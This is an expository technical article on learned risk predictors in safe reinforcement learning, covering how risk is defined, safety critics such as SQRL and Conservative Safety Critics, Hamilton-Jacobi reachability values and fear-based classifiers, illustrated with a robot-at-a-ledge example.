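# Learned Risk Predictors for Safe Reinforcement Learning

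## What risk means in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to make robots walk, grasp objects and find their way through rooms. A real legged robot that tries random movements falls, and a fall can break it or hurt someone nearby. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to keep such accidents rare, both in the finished system and during learning, when this is harder.

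Many safe reinforcement learning methods rely on a risk predictor, a model that learns from past failures how likely an action is to lead to another failure. If the estimate is good, a robot can avoid a dangerous action before taking it. However, the same robot in the same place can have a risk of 0 or 1, depending on how risk is defined.

### States, actions and policies

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of a wheeled robot. An action is what the robot does next, such as braking with a certain force. The policy is the rule that chooses an action in each state, often with some randomness, and today it is usually a neural network. At each time step, the robot takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The record of that step is a transition. A sequence of transitions is a trajectory, and one attempt at the task, from start to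 finish, is an episode.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 37% of its weight. The agent searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms use a critic for this, a network that estimates the expected return from taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. The setup is formally a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) notes that a robot's sensors may miss part of the state, so a policy often has to work from several recent observations.

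Many algorithms also keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that the learner samples repeatedly. The learner then needs less new experience, which is hard to collect on a robot. But the buffer holds transitions from many versions of the policy, including the poor early ones, and this mix matters for risk.

### Costs and constraints

A designer can put safety into the reward by subtracting points for a fall. The main alternative is to keep a second account. In a constrained Markov decision process each step yields a cost c as well as a reward r, and the task becomes:

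maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over many episodes and d is a threshold that the designer picks. The standard reference is a book by Eitan Altman, which Routledge, its publisher, describes as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this kind of constraint among the most popular in the field, in a version where the cost lies between 0 and 1 and has a discount factor of its own. Part of its appeal is that the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so existing algorithms carry over.

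For falls and collisions, the cost can be binary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) uses what they call a strict setting: the cost is 1 if the action leads into an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, a violation ends the trajectory immediately, and the threshold d is 0. Zhang and Guo model this setting on *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008), although that paper has neither a binary cost nor a rule that ends the episode. It defines a transition as "fatal" when its reward drops below a set limit. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) also uses a binary cost and ends the episode on a violation, but it lets the designer set the threshold.

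Because a violation ends the episode, no episode can contain more than one, and the expected total cost equals the probability that an episode contains a violation. A threshold of d = 0.05 then permits a fall in one episode out of twenty. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, point out that a constraint of this kind holds only on average and leaves the agent free to violate it in particular states. For example, a policy that falls every time it starts from one corner, and never otherwise, meets the 0.05 threshold as long as no more than a twentieth of episodes start there. Ruling out such a policy requires an estimate of risk for each state and action.

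### Unsafe states and irrecoverable ones

A robot driving towards a ledge at 3 m/s, with a maximum braking deceleration of 2 m/s², needs v²/2a = 9/4 = 2.25 m to stop. Suppose it is 2 m from the edge. It is still on solid floor, nothing has hit it, and the cost at this step is 0. Yet even with the brakes fully on, it reaches the edge after one second, still moving at 1 m/s, and goes over.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use a similar example, a car that has not yet touched a pedestrian but can no longer stop in time. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. They use "unsafe" for both kinds of state, whereas Zhang and Guo reserve it for states that are themselves failures, which is clearer. The distinction matters in practice because an engineer can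 usually list the failures (on the floor below, in contact with a person) but cannot list the irrecoverable states without knowing the dynamics. One formula captures those dynamics in the ledge example, but nobody has such a formula for a walking robot on rough ground, so the boundary of the irrecoverable states has to be learned from data.

Hans and colleagues had made much the same distinction fourteen years earlier. They call a state "supercritical" if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never follows from it. Their test case, a simplified gas turbine, shows that such a state can still have a high reward. The state consists of the fuel level, between 0 and 1, and a damaging vibration called humming. The controller can change the fuel by only 0.05 per step, and each step multiplies the humming by twice the new fuel level (above a small floor), so humming keeps growing until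 fuel is down to 0.5. Suppose fuel is at 0.9 and humming at 3. By their formula, the reward for arriving there is about 2.9, well over the optimal policy's average of 1.166. But even if the controller cuts fuel at every step, humming rises to 5.1, then 8.2, then 12.2, which is past the fatal limit.

"Irrecoverable" and "supercritical" describe the same states when the world is deterministic, as Thomas and colleagues assume, but they differ when outcomes depend on chance. If every step on a floor carries even a small chance of slipping, no policy can guarantee safety, and the test of Hans and colleagues would mark every state as supercritical. A yes-or-no boundary then can't separate safer states from more dangerous ones, so risk has to be expressed as a probability.

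### Horizon, discount and policy

The obvious definition of risk is the probability of failure after a given action in a given state. This probability is well defined only once one specifies how far ahead to look, how much weight a distant failure gets, and which policy chooses the later actions.

First, risk depends on the horizon, the length of time over which it is measured. Suppose the robot is again 2 m from the ledge with its brakes fully on. It travels 1.25 m in the next half second, so its probability of falling in that time is 0, but its probability of falling within the next second is 1.

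A long horizon therefore looks like the safe choice, and in the ledge example we can work out how long it needs to be. Thomas and colleagues assume that a violation always follows an irrecoverable state within some fixed number of steps. A robot that never exceeds 3 m/s needs at most 1.5 seconds to stop, so if braking cannot prevent a fall, the fall happens within 1.5 seconds. A longer horizon would not identify any more irrecoverable states.

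Looking further ahead can also make a learned predictor less useful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a risk predictor for a simulated four-legged robot, labelling each state by whether the episode ended in failure within the next H steps. Training took place on flat ground, and the tests used stronger pushes on both flat and uneven terrain. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise between staying upright and earning reward, while 50 steps tended to do worse, particularly as the pushes got stronger. The paper's explanation is that labels get noisier as the horizon grows, and the resulting predictor becomes too cautious under unfamiliar conditions. The half-second figure is specific to that robot and simulator. In the ledge example, a horizon that short would miss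 a fall that is already certain.

The second choice is the discount. Thananjeyan and colleagues define risk as the expected sum of future costs, with each cost multiplied by a risk discount γ once for every step it lies ahead. Since an episode has at most one violation, a fall that is certain to happen k steps ahead has a discounted risk of γ^k. The discounted risk equals the probability of ever falling only when γ = 1. Suppose the controller acts every 0.1 seconds and the robot is at 2 m. It goes over the edge by the seventh step without braking and at the tenth with full braking.

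| Risk discount γ | No braking, 7 steps | Full braking, 10 steps | Full braking, controller at 0.01 s, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |

Every entry describes an unavoidable fall. At γ = 0.9, a rule that rejects actions with an estimated risk above 0.4 would still accept the braking robot's action. The last column shows the same fall with a faster controller, and the values are much lower even though the physics is unchanged. Using the same discount on a robot with a different control rate therefore changes the definition of risk.

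Li and colleagues prove that if an episode ends at random after each step with probability 1 − γ, regardless of what the robot does, the discounted safety value is exactly the probability that no violation happens before this random ending. Discounted risk is one minus that probability. Discounting therefore measures risk over a horizon of random length, which at γ = 0.9 averages nine steps, or less than a second for the slower controller. This imprecision is accepted because, without a discount, the recursive equation from which a safety critic learns generally loses the property that guarantees a single, stable solution.

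The third choice is the policy that acts after the first action. The 2 m position can't illustrate this choice, because the robot falls from there under every policy. Suppose instead that the robot is 3 m from the edge, still moving at 3 m/s. It can travel another 0.75 m, or a quarter of a second, before it must start braking. Under the safest available policy, it brakes at once and stops short of the edge, so the risk is 0. Suppose the current policy, which still explores at random, brakes in time on nine runs out of ten. Its risk is 0.1. If the transitions in the replay buffer come mostly from earlier versions of the policy that braked in time on only four runs out of ten, a predictor that fits those transitions accurately will estimate the risk at 0.6.

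In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) ask which policy a safety critic should be trained for. Their main concern is training the critic on the replay buffer. If the buffer includes data from a random policy used at the start of training, even a cautious action looks dangerous because reckless actions followed it. They instead train the critic on fresh runs of a policy that already avoids actions the critic rates as too risky. Thananjeyan and colleagues similarly estimate risk for the combination of policies that controls the robot, a task policy and a recovery policy that takes over in danger.

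One could instead always assume the safest policy. Li and colleagues treat the resulting value, the best achievable probability of staying safe, as a separate quantity. This assumption gives the robot the most freedom, but a risk estimate of 0 that assumes perfect braking is of little use unless something makes the robot brake. Hans and colleagues estimate safety under a specific backup policy, and their turbine experiments show that the results depend heavily on its quality. With a hand-written backup controller, the system explored most of the region that was safe to explore. With a backup policy learned from a short demonstration of 324 transitions, it rejected actions earlier than necessary and explored less, because those actions were riskier with a worse backup policy.

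Probability also comes from ignorance about the world. Li and colleagues point out that the same physical state can carry different risks depending on what the robot has found out so far. Suppose a wet floor would halve the robot's braking power and double its stopping distance to 4.5 m. At 3 m from the ledge, a robot that thinks there is a 30% chance the floor is wet has a risk of 0.3 even under the best policy. A robot that has already tested its brakes on this floor has a risk of 0 if the floor is dry or 1 if it is wet.

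### Why a predictor needs failures

The raw cost signal contains almost none of this information. In the ledge run, it is 0 for nine steps and 1 on the tenth, when no action can help. The mistake was passing the 2.25 m mark at full speed, but the cost at that step was 0, the same as at every harmless step before it. Zhang and Guo describe this problem in their own strict setting, where the constraint can hardly produce a safe policy by itself because there are no intermediate costs before the unsafe state. A designer could write a graded cost by hand, such as one that rises near the ledge. Thananjeyan and colleagues keep the binary cost because it is easier to provide, and rely on the learned risk estimate to propagate delayed costs back to earlier steps.

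A learned risk estimate needs examples of violations. If a record contains none, every label is 0, and a model that outputs 0 everywhere fits the record perfectly. Srinivasan and colleagues concede that "learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states" and propose getting the failures with little added harm: in simulation, with the robot moving slowly, with a person standing by, or from existing records of accidents. Thananjeyan and colleagues begin with a set of recorded violations, which may come from supervised demonstrations or from the robot's earlier mishaps on other tasks. Thomas and colleagues reduce the need for recorded violations by letting the engineer name the unsafe states and learning a model of the robot's motion, which can in principle predict a violation that has never occurred. The model still has to be accurate near the unsafe states, where a careful robot collects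 little data.

The turbine study is an exception, since exploration stayed safe in both of its experiments and still produced a usable estimate of safety. This worked because the reward falls gradually as humming rises, which let Hans and colleagues fit a curve to the lowest rewards they had met and extend it towards the limit. They could not have done this with a cost that is 0 right up to the ledge. It also helped that the turbine had only two state variables.

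Ju and colleagues note that as the policy improves, new data is nearly all safe, and a predictor trained on it can lose its ability to recognise earlier failures. They therefore keep failures in a separate buffer and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it. Any such rebalancing changes the meaning of the predictor's output. A classifier trained on data in which half the examples are failures will give higher probabilities of failure than one trained on the true mix, though these probabilities can be converted exactly from one to the other.

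### Contrastive learning and the density ratio

It comes from contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell examples that belong together from examples paired or drawn at random. Echchahed and Castro describe its common use in reinforcement learning, where a network learns similar internal descriptions for related observations, such as moments close together in time, and separate ones for the rest. For risk the important part is what the output of such a classifier means. Suppose one source produces an example x with probability density p(x) and another with density q(x), and the classifier sees equally many examples from each. Let D(x) be its estimate that x came from the first source. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the best value of D at each x is the one that maximises p log D + q log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives p/D = q/(1 − D), or

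D(x) / (1 − D(x)) = p(x) / q(x)

The odds of the ideal classifier equal the ratio of the two densities, although it has only ever seen examples and labels.

For example, the first source could be steps that came before a fall, and the second all recorded steps. If the situation "3 m from the ledge at 3 m/s" makes up 30% of the first and 2% of the second, the ratio is 15, and the ideal classifier outputs 15/16, or about 0.94. By Bayes' rule, the risk is the ratio multiplied by the overall share of steps that precede a fall. If that share is 4%, the risk is 15 × 0.04 = 0.6, the figure given above for the clumsy policies in the replay buffer. Zhang and Guo build the overall share into the classifier itself, so that its odds give the risk directly. Their method never requires anyone to certify an action as safe. This is an advantage because an episode that ended well may have come within centimetres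 of the edge.

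## Safety critics that learn risk one step at a time

A classifier that separates the steps before a fall from ordinary steps needs labels that are available only after the episode ends, when it is known whether a fall occurred. A safety critic can learn from a single transition by bootstrapping, which means using its own estimate of the risk at the next step in place of the unseen rest of the episode.

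### The recursion

Write c for the violation signal, which is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. Discounted risk is then the average, over many runs, of

c_t + γ c_(t+1) + γ² c_(t+2) + …

Everything after the first term equals γ times the same sum started one step later. If c_t is 1, the episode ends and the later terms vanish. This gives the equation from which a safety critic learns:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

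Here Q(s, a) is the risk of action a in state s, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and E is the average over s′ and a′. The risk is 1 if there is a violation now, and otherwise the risk discount times the average risk at the next step.

If a fall is certain to happen in five steps, the risk with γ = 0.8 is 0.33 now. It rises to 0.41, 0.51, 0.64 and 0.8 over the next four steps, and reaches 1 at the fall. With γ = 0.99, the risk is already 0.95 five steps before the fall.

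The critic has to learn these values. Suppose its estimates start at 0 everywhere. The learner draws a transition from the replay buffer, computes the right-hand side of the equation as a target, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and that target. On the first pass over a run that ended in a fall, only the final state has a target of 1. On the next pass, the state before it gets a target of γ, so high risk estimates spread back one step at a time. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this slowness among the weaknesses of one-step bootstrapping. Another is that errors in the early estimates spread backwards in the same way.

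Training can also become unstable because the target contains the network's own output. A network tends to give neighbouring states similar estimates, so an update that raises the estimate at s usually raises it at s′ too. That raises the target for s, which pushes the estimate at s up further. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore compute the targets with a target network, a delayed copy of the critic that keeps the targets nearly constant while the critic is trained towards them. *FAITH* (2026) updates its copy by Polyak averaging, which moves each weight of the copy a small fraction of the way towards the critic's current weight.

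The factor (1 − c) stops the bootstrapping at a violation. Without it, a robot lying on the floor would add another 1 at every step, and at γ = 0.99 the total would approach 100, which can't be a probability. The factor also keeps out the next recorded state, which after a fall may be the start of a new episode and unrelated to the fall.

### How far ahead a threshold looks

The discount factor γ determines how far ahead a fall can be detected with a fixed risk threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 and γ = 0.8, a certain fall five steps ahead has a score of 0.33, which exceeds the threshold, but at six steps the score is 0.26, which is below it. With γ = 0.99, a certain fall exceeds the same threshold up to 119 steps ahead.

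The output also combines how likely a failure is with how soon it would happen. At γ = 0.8, an estimate of 0.33 could mean that a fall is certain in five steps or that there is a 41% chance of a fall at the very next step. The output is a plain probability of ever failing only when γ = 1.

When γ is 1, however, the recursion no longer has a unique solution. For a robot that stays parked forever, the equation is Q = γQ. The only solution at γ = 0.99 is the correct one, Q = 0, but every number is a solution at γ = 1. A critic that starts with an estimate of 0.7 for this robot already satisfies the equation, so the update does not correct it.

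Discounting makes a safety critic underestimate distant dangers because it shrinks the estimated probability of failure. The error is reversed when the estimate is a probability of success. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probability of reaching a goal without a violation, so a fixed discount makes the estimate too cautious. A correction factor removes much of that caution.

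### SQRL: learning danger on one task for use on another

Srinivasan and colleagues introduced their safety critic in 2020 as part of SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). The method is based on the premise that an agent can learn what is dangerous in a setting where failures do little harm, then apply that knowledge to a task where they are more serious.

In the pre-training phase, the agent practises an easier task where failure is allowed. It learns with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that gives the policy a bonus for staying random, so the agent encounters a wide range of situations. To collect data for the critic, the agent picks actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold. These actions are the most informative because they test the critic near the boundary between accepting and rejecting.

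In the fine-tuning phase, the reward changes and the critic restrains the policy in two ways. First, before each step, the agent samples several candidate actions, discards those whose predicted risk is above the threshold, and chooses among the rest according to the probabilities the policy assigns them. If none is left, it takes the least risky candidate. Second, the policy's training objective penalizes predicted risk above the threshold, so that the policy learns to stop proposing risky actions. The algorithm adjusts the weight of this penalty during training.

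The experiments covered three simulated settings. In a navigation task, the agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a long detour around them, while noise disturbed its movements. A four-legged Minitaur robot practised running at 0.3 m/s and then had to learn to run at 0.4 m/s or cope with 25% more foot friction. A robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom practised turning a cube by 90 degrees and then had to turn it 50% further without dropping it.

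During fine-tuning, SQRL fell in about 1% of navigation episodes. With SQRL, the Minitaur fell around 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as with soft actor-critic without a safety critic. It also learned faster and more steadily because fewer attempts ended early. On the cube task, SQRL dropped the cube least often of any method, but plain soft actor-critic earned more reward. These figures leave out falls during pre-training, so they measure how much safer the second task becomes. The total number of accidents could still be high if pre-training happened on a real robot.

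A working safety critic can be short-sighted. With the default risk discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, the critic catches a failure no more than six steps ahead, even if that failure is certain to happen. At seven steps, the failure scores 0.08, which is below the threshold, so it passes. A Minitaur episode can last 500 steps. Six steps of warning are enough if the robot can save itself in that time, but useless if it needed to brake earlier, like the robot at the ledge.

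Srinivasan and colleagues also varied the threshold on the navigation task. The agent took the detour at 0.05 and went between the pits at 0.2. The researchers interpret 0.2 as the maximum probability of failure. But with the discount of 0.65 that they list for this task, the discounted risk of a certain fall exceeds 0.05 within six steps of the fall but exceeds 0.2 only within three. Raising the threshold therefore made the agent more short-sighted as well as more tolerant of risk.

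They prove that every policy during fine-tuning keeps its discounted risk below the threshold, but the proof relies on assumptions that they do not make for the experiments. The critic must be exactly right, and its training data must cover everything that happens later. Any transition into an unsafe state must have either zero probability or a probability above the threshold, which excludes a floor with a 5% chance of slipping when the threshold is 0.1. Finally, every non-failure state must have an action that can lead to another non-failure state. A robot about to slide over the ledge has no such action, so the proof does not apply to it.

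### Conservative Safety Critics: overestimating on purpose

SQRL relies on an environment where failures do little harm. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar, et al., 2020) does without one, so the agent has to learn the task and its dangers at the same time. The main concern is that the critic will underestimate risk. If the replay buffer contains few examples of an action, the critic's risk estimate for that action may be low only because no data has corrected it yet, and the agent will discover the error by trying the action.

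Their solution is to push the estimates up. They add a term to the critic's loss that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the buffer. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, a method that keeps reward estimates low for unfamiliar actions, and they reverse its sign. If the critic could set each estimate freely, minimising the combined loss would give

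Q(s, a) = target + α (π/β − 1)

where π is the probability that the current policy picks the action, β is the action's share of the buffer's data for that state, and α is the weight of the extra term. With α = 0.5, an action that the policy picks twice as often as the buffer contains it has 0.5 added to its risk. An action that it picks half as often has 0.25 subtracted. The critic therefore overestimates on average over the actions the policy now takes, and it can still underestimate a particular one.

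The agent executes an action only if its estimated risk is at most (1 − γ)(χ − V), where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and V is the failure rate in the previous round of training. This test is very strict; with γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and V = 0.01, the limit is 0.0002. If V is 0.03 or more, the limit is zero or negative and almost no action passes. The agent draws at most 100 candidate actions and, if none passes, executes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

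The main theoretical result is a bound on failures during training. With high probability, the failure probability of each new policy is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate and Δ is the critic's average overestimate. The term δ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and ε is the largest effect that the new policy's choice of actions has on risk in any state. In this formula, a larger overestimate or smaller policy updates allow fewer failures.

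The guarantee is very loose, though. With the experiments' settings, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε. Bharadhwaj and colleagues can only guarantee in advance that ε is at most 2. At that value, the critic would have to overestimate risk by 28 on average to cancel the term, but they cap its output at 1. The proof also requires every executed action to pass the test, and the fallback violates this requirement. They acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate.

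A further theorem shows that if the permitted failure probability shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of training time, total failures grow no faster than the square root of the amount of data. Four times the data therefore brings at most about twice the failures. The constant in this result grows with the number of states and actions, which is infinite for a robot with continuous joints.

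The experimental evidence is better than the bound. The five simulated tasks were steering a point and a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it, pushing a block without leaving a marked area, and walking with a four-legged Laikago robot. In the walking task, every method started from a controller that could already stand. The baselines included a standard algorithm with no safety measures, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 for each failure, constrained policy optimisation (a method that limits expected cost), and a filter based on 20 critics. Over four random seeds, the conservative critic cut failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. Failures fell below the permitted rate after about 500 episodes. Some still occurred when the permitted rate was 0, because a critic that learns only from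 failures cannot prevent them all.

It is less clear how much the overestimation helps. Bharadhwaj and colleagues varied α, which sets its strength, a hundredfold (0.05, 0.5 and 5) and found nearly the same performance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the filter and the limits on policy updates.

Both methods date from 2020, and the ideas they share are still in use. *SEVI* (2026), which trains robots to handle objects in the real world, still defines risk by the discounted recursion and treats a violation as terminal. It also keeps SQRL's separate phases but replaces free practice with recorded failures and recoveries. It relies on a critic that estimates its own uncertainty to make the robot cautious. Other recent work has changed the one-step update, the policy that the critic evaluates, or the quantity it estimates.

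### Which policy should the critic evaluate?

The action a′ in the recursion has to come from some policy, and the choice of policy can matter more than the network or the loss. The robot 3 m from the ledge had a risk of 0, 0.1 or 0.6, depending on the policy. With a threshold of 0.3, a critic that estimates risk under the clumsy policies in the buffer would reject an action that the other two critics would accept.

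SQRL's implementation only partly follows its theory. It collects training runs with the filtered policy, as the theory requires, but takes the next action in each target from the unfiltered policy. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that the critic is too pessimistic at the start of training, so a filter based on it would reject most actions, including the safe ones the agent needs to earn reward.

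Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the options directly. Their simulated robot had to reach a target among pillars, and when the predicted risk of its action exceeded a threshold, a recovery policy took over, as in Recovery RL. They tried three measures of danger:

- a critic for a policy that moves at random
- a critic for a recovery policy trained directly to avoid collisions
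- the distance to the nearest pillar, with no learning at all

The random policy's critic did best, with more reward and fewer collisions than the distance measure. The recovery policy's critic did worse than the distance measure on both counts. This may be because, in maps of the estimates, the random policy's risk fell evenly with distance from a pillar in every direction, while the recovery policy's risk had an irregular shape. Wang and colleagues think the random policy's critic beat plain distance because a critic takes the action into account, and moving away from a pillar is safer than moving towards it from the same spot.

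The result seems to contradict Srinivasan and colleagues, who warn against learning from random behaviour. The difference is probably due to the task. A robot that wanders at random among pillars hits only what is close by, so its risk rises smoothly as it nears a pillar. A walking robot that moves its legs at random falls from almost any state, so a critic for that policy would rate nearly every state as dangerous. The comparison is also weak evidence for a general rule. It used one navigation task and reports the outcome as curves. Each measure of danger also had its own recovery policy, so the critic was not the only thing that changed.

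Even an accurate critic has a further drawback when its recovery policy is very good, because its risk estimate rises abruptly. At the ledge, the estimate jumps from 0 to nearly 1 at the 2.25 m mark. This leaves the task policy the most freedom, but a small error in the position of the jump can cause a fall. A critic for a clumsier recovery policy raises its estimate earlier and more gradually, which wastes some safe space but tolerates more error.

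*FAITH* tries to approximate the best safe behaviour, despite the risk of the sharp boundary. A separate backup policy supplies low-harm actions for the targets, and the task policy trains on reward alone while a filter handles safety. The filter also runs during use, so the robot keeps to the safe behaviour that the estimates assume.

### Measuring the margin instead of the probability

*FAITH* also departs from the 2020 critics in what it estimates. It belongs to a tradition called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which comes from control theory and measures safety as a margin. The starting point is a function h(s) that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, such as the distance to the ledge in metres. The value of a state is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it does its best to keep that minimum high. *CrossSafe* (2026), which uses such values in a filter for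 different robot bodies, gives the recursion as

V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(s′)}

This equation keeps the smallest margin along the way and assumes the best action at each step, whereas a safety critic averages over what comes next. The robot 3 m from the ledge at 3 m/s can stop in 2.25 m, so its value is 0.75 m. At 1 m/s it could stop in 0.25 m, and its value would be 2.75 m. A safety critic that assumes perfect braking gives both states a risk of 0, even though their margins differ by 2 m.

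The two measures differ more when outcomes are random. In the earlier example of a floor with a 30% chance of being wet, the risk under the best policy was 0.3. The full Hamilton-Jacobi formulation, also used in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026), includes an opponent who always picks the worst disturbance. If the opponent can choose a wet floor, the robot needs 4.5 m to stop, so the margin is 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 m and the state counts as unsafe, however unlikely a wet floor is.

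Engineers traditionally computed these values on a grid, which is feasible only for small problems. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 cells and twelve need 10^24. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, turned to reinforcement learning for this reason. As the plain recursion does not guarantee convergence, they added a discount:

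V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min{h(s), max over a of V(s′)}

As with discounted risk, 1 − γ acts as the probability that the episode ends now, in which case only the current margin counts. Discounting makes this value short-sighted, like the safety critic's. Suppose the margin is +1 until a certain failure and −1 from then on. The value k steps before the failure is 1 − 2γ^k, so the state wrongly appears safe when failure is four or more steps away at γ = 0.8, or 69 or more at γ = 0.99. A common remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training. *FAITH* keeps γ below 1 and describes the result as a practical estimate rather than a certificate. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises earlier discounted versions for changing what the value means and proposes a recursion that preserves the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

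Chen and colleagues address both the discount and the slow backward spread of information with one update. It takes the worst margin over a random number of steps along a recorded run, about 100 on average in their main setting. It includes the network's own estimate at the last step only with a probability that shrinks as the number of steps grows. On a humanoid robot, in simulation and on hardware, this update located the boundary of the safe region more accurately than the one-step discounted update.

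Their value, like the safety value of Rao and colleagues, describes a given policy rather than the best possible control. Whether a value describes a given policy or the best possible control is therefore separate from whether it measures a margin or a probability. Rao and colleagues note that the states a given policy can keep safe always lie within the largest set that any policy could keep safe. They learn the current policy's safety value and use it to limit that policy's expected reward, which brought violations close to zero in simulated tests.

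Margins have a clear advantage over violation signals when they can be measured. A robot that stops 20 cm from a ledge produces a useful margin to train on, but its violation signal is 0, the same as for a robot in the middle of the room. Classical Hamilton-Jacobi analysis can also protect a real machine if the model is simple and has few variables. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019), a quadrotor learned to fly without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a single moving point. Hamilton-Jacobi values are the better choice for such systems when the limits on disturbances are known and no crash is acceptable.

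For many robots, however, there is no obvious margin. Chen and colleagues had to build one for balance from the body's height and tilt, and they used 1 or −1 for contact with a ball. A safety critic needs only a yes-or-no signal. It also suits tasks where chance matters and some risk is acceptable. Several learned Hamilton-Jacobi methods handle chance by averaging the margin over possible next states, which can hide a rare disaster. If a robot stops 0.75 m short of the edge 99% of the time and otherwise ends up 3 m past it, its average margin is still 0.71 m. An accurate safety critic with little discounting would estimate the risk at about 1%.

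## Contrastive classifiers that separate dangerous actions from ordinary ones

A safety critic propagates risk estimates backwards one step at a time, and its early errors propagate with them. A classifier can avoid this by learning from finished runs, where each state-action pair is labeled by whether a violation followed.

Dangerous state-action pairs are easy to label. If a robot drove off a ledge, every pair in that run led to a violation at least once. It is harder to label pairs as safe, because a run that ended well may have been a near miss. Zhang and Guo consider an ordinary binary classifier impractical because labeling a pair safe requires knowing that it never leads to an unsafe state, which no finite record can establish.

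Whether safe examples are missing depends on what the label describes. If it describes the run, then a run that finished without a violation is a true negative, even if it was a near miss. Suppose robots have been in the same situation ten times and fell three times. A classifier trained on three 1s and seven 0s for that input minimizes the usual logarithmic loss by outputting 0.3, which is the risk. Labeling lucky runs as safe does no harm, because the risk is a probability and should reflect luck. Ju and colleagues label their data in roughly this way, with a fixed horizon.

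Negative examples are missing in two situations. First, the designer may want the label to record whether the action itself was dangerous. A dangerous action can still turn out well, so a good outcome doesn't show that the action was safe. Second, the run may stop before anyone knows its outcome, because time ran out or a safety rule halted it.

### Intrinsic fear: a fixed window before each failure

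An early method labels the last few steps before a failure as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) developed it in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* to deal with forgetting in deep Q-networks. These networks estimate the return of each available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. As the agent improves, it fails less often, and old failures drop out of the replay buffer. The network then stops giving low values to the states that led to those failures, so the agent drifts back to them and fails again.

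Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which takes a state and gives a number between 0 and 1. When a run ends in a violation, the last k states go into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the run go into a safe buffer. Lipton and colleagues call k the fear radius. Each training batch for the fear model takes half its states from the danger buffer, with label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with label 0. The danger buffer keeps old failures in the training data, like the separate failure buffer of Ju and colleagues. The agent's own training target for an action is then

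reward + highest estimated return at the next state − λ · fear at the next state

where λ, the fear factor, sets the strength of the penalty.

One test was a game called Adventure Seeker, in which a player walks along a hill and earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes past either end. Each move covers a hundredth of the hill, with random noise of about the same size. The ordinary agent quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it collapsed into always walking uphill and over the edge. With a fear radius of 5, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Lipton and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy for forgetting by replaying the failures more often to the ordinary agent, but it did not help. They conclude that a better memory of the failure is not enough and that the agent also needs a zone of danger around it.

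The radius of that zone strongly affected results in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. Lipton and colleagues found that the failing agents' fear model gave a non-zero output only for the five moves before each failure, when it was too late to correct the cart's course. They settled on a radius of 20. In the more successful runs, the fear model often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, and Lipton and colleagues suspect these intermediate values helped the agent learn.

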